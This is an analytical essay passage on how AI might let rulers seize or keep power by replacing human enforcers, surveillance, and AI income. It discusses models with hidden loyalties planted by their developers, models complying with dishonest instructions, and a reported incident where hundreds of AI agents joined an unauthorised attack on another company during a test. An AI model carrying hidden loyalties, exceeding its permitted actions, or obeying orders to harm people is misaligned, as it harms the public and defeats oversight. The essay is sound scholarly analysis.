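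Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, cites archival research that found many of Milgram's participants doubted the shocks were real. He also argues that Milgram refined the procedure to produce high rates of obedience, and that interviewers pressed participants to describe their actions as obeying. If many participants thought nobody was getting hurt, these obedience rates exaggerate what people would do to a real victim. But doubt about the shocks does not easily explain why two defiant colleagues made such a difference, since participants in that version had much the same reasons to be suspicious.

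### Obedience as belief in a cause

Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that people obey an authority when they identify with its cause, rather than blindly, as Milgram's results are often taken to show. Milgram's participants tended to continue when the experimenter said that the experiment required it, and typically refused when he told them that they had no choice. Some later said they were happy to have been of service to science. Haslam and Reicher see the same pattern in Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. He worked out many of the practical details himself, and defied his superior, Heinrich Himmler, when he thought Himmler was not committed enough to the killing.

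The evidence about the experimenter's prompts is weaker than it looks, because he gave the direct order only after gentler prompts had failed, so the people who heard it were already the most reluctant. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, tested the theory more directly with an online version of Milgram's task. In two studies, participants continued longer when they thought they were advancing neuroscience than when they thought they were advancing social science, which seemed less like real science to them. A third study did not reproduce the difference.

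If Haslam and Reicher are right, Hume was right that soldiers have to believe in something, and a ruler may lose his army if his soldiers stop believing in his cause. But believers are also more useful to him than people who only comply. La Boétie noticed that a tyrant expects his courtiers to anticipate his wishes as well as follow his orders. A machine that did only what it was told would be a poor substitute for someone like Eichmann, but one that could pursue a vague goal on its own initiative might replace him.

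### When soldiers refuse

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials announced that they had taken power from Mikhail Gorbachev, whom they were holding at his holiday home in Crimea. The group included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so it formally commanded every armed force in the country. It sent tanks into Moscow. Crowds gathered to protect the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, was calling for a general strike, and some tank crews sided with him. The plotters prepared to storm the building on the night of 20 August, but officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to take part, and several senior army and air force commanders also held back. The next day the defence minister withdrew the troops and the coup collapsed.

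Much of what is known about these refusals comes from the officers themselves, who spoke after the coup had failed, when having opposed it was an advantage. The plotters also made mistakes, such as failing to arrest Yeltsin at the start, and witnesses disagree about whether they ever gave a final order to attack. Some officers may have been waiting to see who would win. Still, whatever the officers' motives, the plotters could not use unreliable forces.

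One commander's refusal does not always stop a crackdown. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best formations, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Because enough other commanders obeyed, the leadership could replace him and send in his troops along with other units. The soldiers killed hundreds of people or more, and a court martial sentenced Xu to prison.

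In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Campaigns did much better when soldiers and police changed sides, and large nonviolent campaigns were especially likely to bring this about. Chenoweth and Stephan reasoned that a crowd drawn from the whole society probably includes the soldiers' friends and relatives, and that soldiers are less willing to fire on people who pose no danger to them.

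These figures may overstate how much defections matter. Soldiers often abandon a government because it is already losing, in which case the defection is partly a result of the campaign's success. The dataset also leaves out movements that the police crushed before they grew large. Nonviolent campaigns have also succeeded less often since the book appeared. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, partly because governments had learned to deal with them. Rulers can also recruit enforcers who have few ties to the protesters. In 2011 Bahrain's Sunni monarchy used security forces recruited largely from Sunnis, including foreigners, against a mainly Shia uprising, and very few members of these forces defected.

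Human enforcers are therefore an unreliable check on a ruler, but he still has to choose them, pay them and worry about them, and he cannot be sure in advance which of them will obey.

### How AI could remove the check

The fear that machines might remove this check is older than today's AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned that an army of robot soldiers might tempt leaders to use it against their own government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the argument in much more detail in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They observe that staging a coup today requires persuading soldiers to cooperate. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The report describes three ways advanced AI could change this.

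A leader could openly replace people with AI systems loyal only to him, but he may not need to demand that loyalty explicitly. Suppose an army deploys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody has specified which takes priority when they conflict. The robots might then follow an illegal order that many soldiers would have refused. A head of state who is formally commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to insist that the machines obey him, and a war or other emergency would make it harder for anyone to object.

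AI systems could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while really serving someone else. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to arrange this, because he could control how the systems are made. Rulers have always had to worry about spies among their officials, but copies of a single compromised model could make up an entire workforce.

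Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. This would give them an advantage even if no government had automated its army. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about companies' internal use of AI, describes a similar danger in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of a new system that nobody outside can inspect.

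These dangers reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could more easily give other systems a hidden loyalty, and those systems could give bad advice to his opponents. Forethought also argues that the coup's leader could later replace the people who had helped him. In Myerson's model, captains trust their ruler because together they can depose him, but once machines can do their work, he can safely break his promises to them. Captains who foresaw this would refuse to help him, which might prevent some coups. But they may not realise how dispensable they are, or each may fear missing out if the coup succeeds without him.

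*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone plans a coup. A government normally has to avoid antagonising its security forces and the part of the population they come from, and has to fear mass unrest. Automating the police and army for ordinary reasons, such as cost, would weaken both restraints. Better surveillance would weaken them further by helping a government stop protests before they grow.

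### What the argument takes for granted

Several of the argument's premises describe things that have already happened. Coups have needed soldiers, but some have succeeded with only a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out, so a plotter would not need to automate the whole army. Researchers have also trained models that hide their aims, although Forethought acknowledges that this deception was basic and easy to discover.

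The other premises are forecasts. The April 2025 report said that all three dangers required AI much more capable than any that then existed. It noted broad disagreement about when, or whether, AI would surpass human experts, but said that many researchers and industry leaders thought this could plausibly happen within five or ten years. The military version of the argument also requires robots that can do everything a soldier does, which would take significant technical progress.

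Forethought expects military competition to push armed forces into using autonomous weapons without adequate safeguards. It also expects the number of leading AI projects to shrink as costs rise. Governments could prevent either outcome, and armies have reasons to be careful with weapons that might obey the wrong person. Hidden loyalties in AI systems will be a serious danger only if they are harder to detect than to create, and Forethought concedes that detection methods will improve too.

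A coup could be much more likely to succeed if the plotter needs fewer people to obey. Suppose it needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each is 90% likely to obey, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If machines reduce the number to three, the chance rises to about 73%. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and Milgram's results suggest that one refusal makes others more likely.

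Copies of a single AI model would also differ from human commanders in that they might all respond to an order in the same way. If they did, a plotter whose model was 90% likely to obey would have a 90% chance of getting a thousand copies to cooperate and a 10% chance of losing the whole force.

### Whether machines refuse

The calculation does not establish how likely an AI system is to obey an improper order. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared people and AI models on a much smaller offence. In the main task, participants saw a series of die rolls and received one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting.

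For the comparison, 390 participants wrote instructions to human and machine agents. The researchers then gave the instructions to the AI model GPT-4 and to 975 people, who earned money by complying. They later added GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. A second experiment used a tax task, in which agents could under-report income and so reduce a donation to the Red Cross.

People and models nearly always complied when told to be honest. When told to be completely dishonest, people complied about 25% to 40% of the time across the two tasks, while the models complied about 95% of the time in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The wording of the instructions does not explain the difference, because the models still complied with dishonest instructions written for people, and many people still refused those written for machines.

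The researchers also tried adding warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity barely changed the behaviour of the three newer models. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. But a ruler giving the instructions would have no reason to add this ban.

Delegation also affected the people giving instructions. About 95% of participants reported the rolls honestly when they did so themselves, but only about 15% chose complete accuracy when they could set a machine's goal on a dial from accuracy to profit. Apparently, many people who would not lie, or tell a machine to lie, were willing to ask for profit and leave the method to the machine. Something similar may explain why 37 of 40 of Milgram's participants continued when another person gave the shocks. AI might therefore weaken the human check even where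 people stay in their posts, because an official could set a target without ordering or watching what the machine does to meet it.

Misreporting a die roll for a few cents is far less serious than arresting a judge. The models complied less in the tax task, where the harm was more familiar, and they might refuse far more often if asked to help overthrow a government. Developers have since replaced all four models, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. But the experiment shows that an AI agent can comply where many people would refuse, even when refusing costs those people money.

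### Disobedient machines and rival machines

Recent events suggest that nobody can yet depend on AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined an unauthorised attack on another company, Hugging Face. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in internal tests. A plotter who relied on such systems would take a great risk, since they might expose his plan or pursue some aim of their own.

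But the Alpha officers declined to attack, while these agents attacked without permission, so the agents' unreliability offers no protection to a victim. The incident also shows that large numbers of AI agents can act together without a human commander, which is very difficult for frightened citizens to do.

Unreliability may also be temporary. OpenAI has strong commercial and safety reasons to make its models stay within their limits, and a plotter who could set those limits would want the same. Although a model that reliably does what its operator has authorised is safer for most people to use, it is more dangerous when the operator is a plotter. He also might not wait until the technology is ready. Forethought points out that someone might stage a coup with AI that only appears to be loyal, and succeed for a time before losing control of it.

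No one has exclusive access to advanced AI yet. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the leading closed ones. With a gap that short, opposition parties, courts and rival companies could examine the systems of someone plotting to seize power, or answer his propaganda, using AI nearly as good as his own.

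Open models could help a ruler too. A company that sells access to a closed model can cut him off, but nobody can withdraw a model he has already downloaded, and he can train it further to suit himself. An estimate based on published models misses those that companies use only internally. Forethought expects companies to keep their most dangerous capabilities from the public, for good safety reasons, and thinks four months could become a very long lead if AI began to speed up its own development. A court with a similar model would still have less power than a ruler who also has the drones and the data centres.

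### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from asking how long each function of the state, such as collecting taxes, guarding prisons or dispersing crowds, would continue if everyone who now works in it refused to. A tax office might run for months on software, while a prison without guards would probably fail within a day. Researchers would also have to count the people who keep the machines running. An automated army would still need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and a few hundred technicians who could shut it down might have more power over a ruler than a hundred thousand replaceable conscripts. If every important function still depended on such people, a ruler would still have to keep some people satisfied, though AI would have changed which ones.

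Another useful study would test whether AI models refuse unlawful orders under realistic conditions. Asking a model to help with a coup is too easy a test, because people who order a coup seldom call it one. The Soviet plotters claimed that Gorbachev was ill and that they were acting under the constitution. A better test would give a model pairs of orders that differ only in whether they are lawful, with plausible official justifications for both, and compare its answers with those of serving officers. The model should have no reason to suspect a test, since that might change its behavior. To pass, it would also need to carry out the lawful orders, because no army would use a system that refused everything.

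Even a good result would apply only to the model as tested. A model's refusals come from its training, so a ruler who controlled the training could remove them and keep the model. An officer who won't fire on a crowd brings that reluctance to the job, and a ruler can get rid of it only by removing him.

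## Whether AI would make authoritarian rule last longer

A dictator who used AI to seize power would still have to keep it. About half of the autocratic regimes that Geddes, Wright and Frantz studied ended within 14 years. Mass protests brought down some of them. In others, the ruler's allies turned on him, the economy collapsed, or he died and his successors changed course. Many rulers also failed to notice how unpopular they had become. AI might remove one of these dangers without changing the others.

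### Crowds and cameras

The most careful evidence on AI and revolt comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with local security agencies' contracts for facial-recognition AI. Unrest included public demands and threats as well as street protests. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases of the AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the AI, police departments were hiring fewer people and putting more of their recruits in desk jobs.

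It is harder to tell whether the technology worked. Police bought more facial-recognition AI where there had been unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look like a cause of protest. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the fact that when unrest was breaking out somewhere in China, local weather such as thunder and rain helped determine whether it also broke out in a particular prefecture. They tested whether weather that usually favours unrest had less effect where police already had more facial-recognition AI.

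A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and cameras cut it by about half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no reliable effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local government.

The weather varied almost at random, but police forces chose how much AI to buy, and those that bought a lot may also have found other ways to prevent protest. In two of the four versions of the main test, the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Few local protests threaten the Communist Party, and Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's stability mainly to AI.

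The contracts also helped the suppliers. Two years after its first security contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers. Such firms were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms that had won other government contracts in places with similar unrest, a large difference given that very few of these firms exported at all. A government that buys surveillance technology because it fears protest can therefore help improve the technology that other governments buy.

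Facial recognition should be most useful to a government at the start of a revolt. If police can identify the first few protesters and arrest them that night, the people in Kuran's account who wait for others to protest first may never see a crowd large enough to join. But this tactic fails when a grievance is so widespread that thousands of people come out at once. In November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in Ürümqi, protests against China's COVID-19 restrictions spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities within days. Police later traced many of the protesters, partly through their phones. Within two weeks the government had dropped most of the restrictions, although the spread of the virus and the cost of lockdowns may have influenced it more than the protests did.

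In 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed a ban on Budapest's Pride march and let the police use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended. Well over 100,000 people marched anyway, and the police decided not to fine them. But a fine is a mild punishment, and a government willing to imprison or torture marchers would have deterred more of them.

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used by states, including China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data on people in Xinjiang and flags some of them to the police, and Sfera, a facial-recognition system in Moscow's metro. The researchers found similar problems in the systems that democracies use, including the use of administrative records for law enforcement and staff who did not follow the rules on human oversight. These findings suggest that an elected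 leader who turned authoritarian would inherit much of the equipment he needed, but six selected cases cannot show whether such systems make a regime last longer.

AI is also changing censorship. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples, apparently meant to help a language model find politically sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and about police officers extorting money from businesses. Older filters search for banned words, which people avoid by using jokes and allusions, but a language model can often identify what these refer to. The leak did not show who ran the system or how accurate it was.

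### Rivals inside the regime

Coups have removed far more dictators than popular uprisings have. Plotters need to find out who would join them, and AI could search officials' messages, movements and bank accounts for signs of plotting. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that, unlike officials, AI systems do not take bribes or build their own power bases if a ruler can control them.

But somebody has to run the surveillance. In 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, Kim Jae-gyu, shot dead President Park Chung-hee, whom he was supposed to protect. An intelligence chief who could read every general's messages would be even more dangerous. A ruler could have the system report to him alone, but he would depend on the engineers who maintained it, and he could not easily check whether one of them had secretly designed it to serve someone else.

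A ruler who watches the elite too closely could also lose their support. If AI let the ruler break up any meeting at which Myerson's captains might depose him, they would have no reason to trust his promises or risk their lives fighting a challenger. He would be safer from conspiracy but weaker in a civil war, unless machines could fight in the captains' place.

### A ruler who does not need his subjects

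States have long depended on their people for work, taxes and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this dependence has done much to make governments treat people well, perhaps more than elections have. A government that wants a productive economy has to build schools and enforce contracts, and educated people with some property are harder to ignore. On this argument, such investments helped bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan two generations later.

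AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens without anyone planning it. Governments that rely on taxing wages need people to keep working. If companies replaced their workers with AI, governments would collect less tax from wages and more from AI profits. They could use this revenue to pay everyone an income, but that would not restore people's influence, because people would then depend on the government's payments.

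In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) think powerful institutions invest in people because people are profitable or can threaten those in power. They think AI could remove the first reason entirely, and they compare this to the "resource curse" that affects many countries rich in oil or minerals. As a warning sign, they suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

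Olson's stationary bandit helps show when the argument works. In the earlier example, output was 100(1−t) at tax rate t, and a settled autocrat collected 25 by taxing half of it. Suppose machines also earn him an income, M, that doesn't depend on what his subjects do. His best tax rate is still one-half, because a higher rate would bring in less, so the new income does not by itself lead him to tax more.

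His reason for restraint weakens when machines also make people's work less valuable. Let a be the value of their work as a fraction of what it was before, so that taxing them brings in 25a. Public services such as schools, clinics and policing cost the ruler c. With these services, people work and do not rebel. Without them, they produce nothing he can tax, and there is a probability p that they overthrow him and he loses M as well. Providing the services pays if

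25a + pM > c.

The first term is what he gains from people's work, and the second is what he gains by keeping them quiet. With c set at 10, the result depends on both:

| | a | M | p | Gain from services | Does he provide them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He lives on people's work | 1 | 0 | 15% | 25 | Yes |
| Machines do most of the work | 0.1 | 100 | 15% | 17.5 | Yes |
| Machines also help suppress revolt | 0.1 | 100 | 2% | 4.5 | No |

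In the second row, people's work is worth little to the ruler, but he still looks after them because a revolt would do him so much harm. In the third row, neither their work nor the threat of revolt gives him a reason to look after them. He could also profit more by giving machines the land and electricity that people use, as Olson's rancher would if he found a better use for his pasture than cattle.

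The model includes only money and survival. A ruler might also have a conscience or want to be admired, and one who loved to domineer, in Adam Smith's sense, would need people to dominate. The model also leaves out elections. Pensioners do little paid work, but democratic governments treat many of them generously because they vote. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that elections could lose much of their influence if AI changed society faster than voters could respond. The argument is still strongest for countries where elections already have little influence.

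### What oil money has done

Governments funded by oil are the closest existing test, because they too can manage without taxing their people's work. Many studies have found that oil-rich autocracies are less likely to become democracies. But these countries may have differed from others before anyone found oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. If oil helps dictators stay in power, a country should become less democratic, or democratise more slowly, as its resource income rises, but they found no such tendency.

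Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that treating the long period as a whole hides a change in who received the money. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over their oil industries, and since about 1980 autocracies with more oil have been less likely to democratise. If this is right, the location of the oil matters less than whether the ruler gets the revenue. A dictator who rented AI from an American or Chinese company would be in a weaker position, like that of oil states before the 1970s, because the company could take most of the profit or cut him off.

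More statistics of the same kind may not settle the dispute. Ross suggests in his review, *Politics of the resource curse*, that scholars have already learned about as much as they can from datasets with one observation per country per year. He sees more promise in comparing regions within a country, where the data are often better.

Part of the disagreement may also come from combining two questions: whether oil helps existing dictatorships survive, and whether it turns democracies into dictatorships. It could do the first without the second. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

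Dictatorships with similar oil income can also treat people differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one man ruled each country throughout that time. Deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman between 1971 and 2010, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that such differences depend on how much rulers fear being overthrown. Oman's sultan faced a left-wing rebellion in Dhofar province until the mid-1970s. His situation resembles the second row of the table, in which a ruler with plenty of other income spends money on his people because they could still threaten his rule.

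Income from AI might protect a ruler better than oil has. Economic collapse has ended long dictatorships, as in Indonesia, where Suharto resigned in 1998 after 32 years in power during the Asian financial crisis. Oil states face the same danger because prices fall and wells run dry. Drago and Laine point out that AI does not run out and keeps improving. Economists have often argued that dictatorships hold back innovation because inventors fear that the ruler will take what they build. Findings by Beraja and colleagues suggest that surveillance technology is an exception, since state demand for it also helped firms develop commercial products. But a regime that relied on imported chips could lose its AI income much faster than an oil field empties.

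### What the ruler can find out

On 21 December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu called a mass rally in Bucharest to show that Romanians supported him. The crowd began to jeer, and he fled the next day. A ruler with better information might not have held the rally, or might have made concessions in time. AI could provide such information by analysing what people post, buy and search for, so the ruler would not have to rely on officials who are afraid to report bad news.

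Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could leave dictators even less well informed. In a dictatorship, citizens hide their opinions and officials falsify their figures, so a machine-learning system learns from misleading data. The ruler then acts on its advice, people adjust their behaviour to the new policy, and the next round of data is no better. Democracies also collect biased data, but elections and a free press give them more chances to notice mistakes.

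The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested part of this argument. He trained AI to censor Chinese social media posts and found that it was less accurate when earlier censorship and repression had left less relevant material to train on. The loss was greater in a crisis, when a government would most need the AI, because people started to say things they had previously kept to themselves. Adding more data of the same kind did little to help, but adding material from uncensored websites abroad restored some of the lost accuracy.

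The argument is weaker where AI can observe what people do as well as what they say. Someone who praises the president online may still search for ways to move savings abroad. Police can also find many dissidents without knowing what the average citizen thinks. But the engineers who build these systems would face the same problem as earlier advisers. They could be dismissed if their model measured the ruler's popularity accurately, so they would have a strong reason to train it to produce results that please him.

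Bad information does not always shorten a dictator's rule. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials exaggerated the harvest and the state took grain that farmers needed to live on. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed, but Mao Zedong remained leader until his death in 1976.

### After the ruler dies

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan observed that the Soviet Union and China both became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died, because the new leaders chose to relax control. The famine under Mao had not had that effect in China. Caplan concluded that succession is the main weakness of totalitarian rule, and he worried about technologies that might remove that weakness, such as drugs that greatly extend a ruler's life. He also thought totalitarianism would last longest under a world government, because people would have no freer and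 richer countries to compare it with. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand.

AI might let a ruler control policy after his death. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that sufficiently advanced AI could enforce a fixed set of goals for an extremely long time. People forget, compromise and retire, but an AI system could store exact copies of its instructions and check that nobody had altered them. A successor could not reject the old leader's methods, as Nikita Khrushchev rejected many of Stalin's, if the police took orders from an AI system that still followed those methods.

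A ruler would have good reasons not to build an AI to carry out his wishes after his death. It would need the power to overrule everyone in the country, including him if he changed his mind. His heirs would also want to persuade him to change its instructions while he was still alive. Today's AI is nowhere near reliable enough for the task, and he could not test in advance whether it would work after he died.

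The information problem also counts against Caplan's forecast. A regime that lasted a thousand years would need accurate information to cope with diseases, technologies and shortages that its founder never imagined. Yang's experiment suggests that free countries supply some of that information. Under a world government, there would be no foreign example to make people discontented, but the government's AI would also lose the uncensored writing that helps it understand them. Such a government could remain in power while running the world very badly, as long as it had no rival to defeat it.

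### Reasons to doubt the forecast

These arguments mostly assume that governments can soon use powerful AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will take decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from a new technology. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, since owners first had to redesign their buildings around it. If running a tax system or an army with AI takes as long, courts, parties and protesters will have time to respond. Surveillance may spread faster, because the police can add it to the work they already do. The Chinese agencies that Beraja and colleagues studied bought more AI within three months of unrest.

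*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, assume that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. But workers who are losing their jobs can still vote in many countries, and in others they can strike or riot. They may force a government to slow AI progress before it has the machines it would need to ignore them.

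Rivalry between states could prolong authoritarian rule or shorten it. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that rivalry will speed up automation, because a government that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that does not. But rivals shelter exiles, broadcast uncensored news and refuse to sell chips to one another. They can also hack a dictator's AI, which would be especially dangerous to a regime that had put its police and army under one system.

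Predictions about earlier technologies are a further reason for caution. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) George Orwell imagined televisions that watched their viewers. Forty years later Ronald Reagan predicted that the microchip would bring down totalitarianism. In 2000 Bill Clinton compared China's attempts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to the wall, but China has since built the most extensive system of internet censorship in the world.

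In Germany, the political effect of radio depended on who controlled it. Maja Adena and colleagues found in 2015 that radio reduced support for the Nazis between 1929 and 1932, when the Weimar government controlled the political news, and increased it after Hitler took over the stations in 1933. If AI works the same way, it will most help regimes that already control the companies and data centres, and a dictator who depends on foreign suppliers may gain much less.

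## Whether AI would raise the demand for strong rulers

More than half of the long-lasting dictators who took office in the 2000s were originally elected, so an ambitious politician may need votes before he can use AI to rule without them. AI could help him win those votes by making people fear for their jobs or fear the technology itself, by persuading them, or by getting them used to leaving decisions to machines. Researchers have studied all four possibilities but have seldom measured support for a ruler without checks, which matters most here.

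### Losing work to a machine

It is not yet clear how many jobs AI has eliminated. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. Wu (September 2026) found no spike in graduate unemployment. Both findings could be right, because a graduate who cannot find a programming job and works in a café counts as employed.

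The most direct test of whether such losses create demand for a strongman predates ChatGPT. For *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes* (2025), Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc surveyed 3,500 Americans between December 2021 and January 2022. They asked participants to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 people. One group read that the company was moving production abroad, another that new technology was replacing the workers, and a third that the company was going bankrupt. Participants then rated which kinds of leader would best prevent such layoffs. The authoritarian options were a politician who does not feel constrained by the rules, one who understands that force is sometimes necessary, and one who helps local people even if it upsets the rest of the country.

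People were more likely to think that political leaders should prevent the layoffs when the cause was offshoring (by about 14 percentage points) or automation (by about 9) than when it was bankruptcy. But only offshoring made the authoritarian leaders more attractive, by about 5%, and the difference between its effect and automation's was statistically significant.

The fear account does not easily explain this result. A worker can do as little about a robot as about a factory moving to Mexico, so if people turned to strong leaders to make up for a loss of control, automation should have had a similar effect. The dominance account fits the result better, because offshoring benefits an identifiable group of foreigners and automation does not. Baccini and colleagues suggest this explanation among others, but did not test it. They also asked who would be best at preventing layoffs, and someone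 could think a rule-breaker would be effective without wanting to be governed by one.

Voters may come to blame other people for the harm AI does. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) note that during earlier waves of automation, populist parties directed blame towards trade and immigration. In their November 2023 survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians, 37.5% expected AI to replace workers' skills, lower wages and harm consumers. These people were more likely than those optimistic about AI to favour cutting immigration, which has little to do with AI. They were also more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in the United States and for the left-wing New Democrats in Canada.

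People cast these votes in 2020 and 2021, before most had heard of generative AI, so beliefs about it cannot have caused the votes. More likely, people who already distrusted the winners of the modern economy expected AI to benefit the same winners. A politician could still use that suspicion.

News about AI and jobs seems to affect trust in democracy. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analyses a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy. In experiments with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States, participants who read that AI would replace workers reported less trust in democracy, and less willingness to take part in political decisions about AI, than those who read that it would create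 jobs. Because the experiments compared bad news with good news, the good news may have produced some of the difference. A person who loses faith in democracy may also stop voting rather than look for a strong ruler.

When researchers ask people what they want done about AI, most name ordinary policies. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who had read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce employment and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement from an imaginary politician raised the share wanting intervention by 6.7 points. But the statements also moved people away from the most one-sided petitions about AI, because optimists responded more to bad news and pessimists to good news. Optimistic and balanced statements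 lowered the share willing to sign any petition by about 3 points.

Graham and Svolik found that voters forgive undemocratic candidates mainly when the alternative is a party they strongly oppose. If AI does not divide voters, it should therefore protect such candidates less than other issues do. But the imaginary politician had no party, and once real parties take sides on AI, their supporters may follow them.

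Studies disagree about how workers vote when their jobs are exposed to automation or AI. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* reports considerable evidence that workers threatened by earlier automation became more supportive of populist and radical-right parties. *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* finds a similar pattern for AI in 26 European countries. But *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* finds that in Western Europe, people in occupations exposed to AI are less likely to support the populist right and more likely to support the mainstream right. Exposure here means that AI could do some of the tasks in a person's occupation. A lawyer whose work AI speeds up and a translator whose work it takes away may both count as exposed, but there is little reason to expect them to vote alike.

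The evidence that AI job losses would increase demand for authoritarian rule is therefore weak. Such losses may lower trust in democracy and increase demand for government action, but the best experiment found no increase in support for authoritarian leaders.

### Fear of the technology itself

People may also fear that AI will escape control or help someone cause a catastrophe. A government could then ask for emergency powers, arguing that courts and legislatures are too slow to deal with AI. The closest research is about regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to study how trust and perceived risk relate to support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. Supporting a ban is different from wanting an unchecked ruler, because a legislature can restrict AI companies without giving up any control over the president.

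Earlier experiments give little reason to expect a large effect, because frightening people about disease or terrorism has changed their willingness to submit to authority only slightly, if at all. Warnings about AI may not even frighten people. In a March 2024 experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, researchers told Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The date had little effect on how worried they were. An actual disaster would probably have more effect than a prediction, as a war does.

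Fear of AI could also turn people against the government. *Suspicious of AI?* finds that people who see AI as more autonomous are more inclined to believe conspiracy theories about it. Someone who suspects that officials and technology companies are hiding the truth is unlikely to want those officials to have emergency powers, but might be drawn to an outsider who promises to expose them.

So far, the case that fear of AI would make people want a strong ruler rests mostly on analogy with other threats. Researchers may already have the data for a better test. If a survey about democracy was under way in July 2026, when news broke of the attack on Hugging Face, they could compare the answers people gave before and after the news.

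### Persuasion by chatbot

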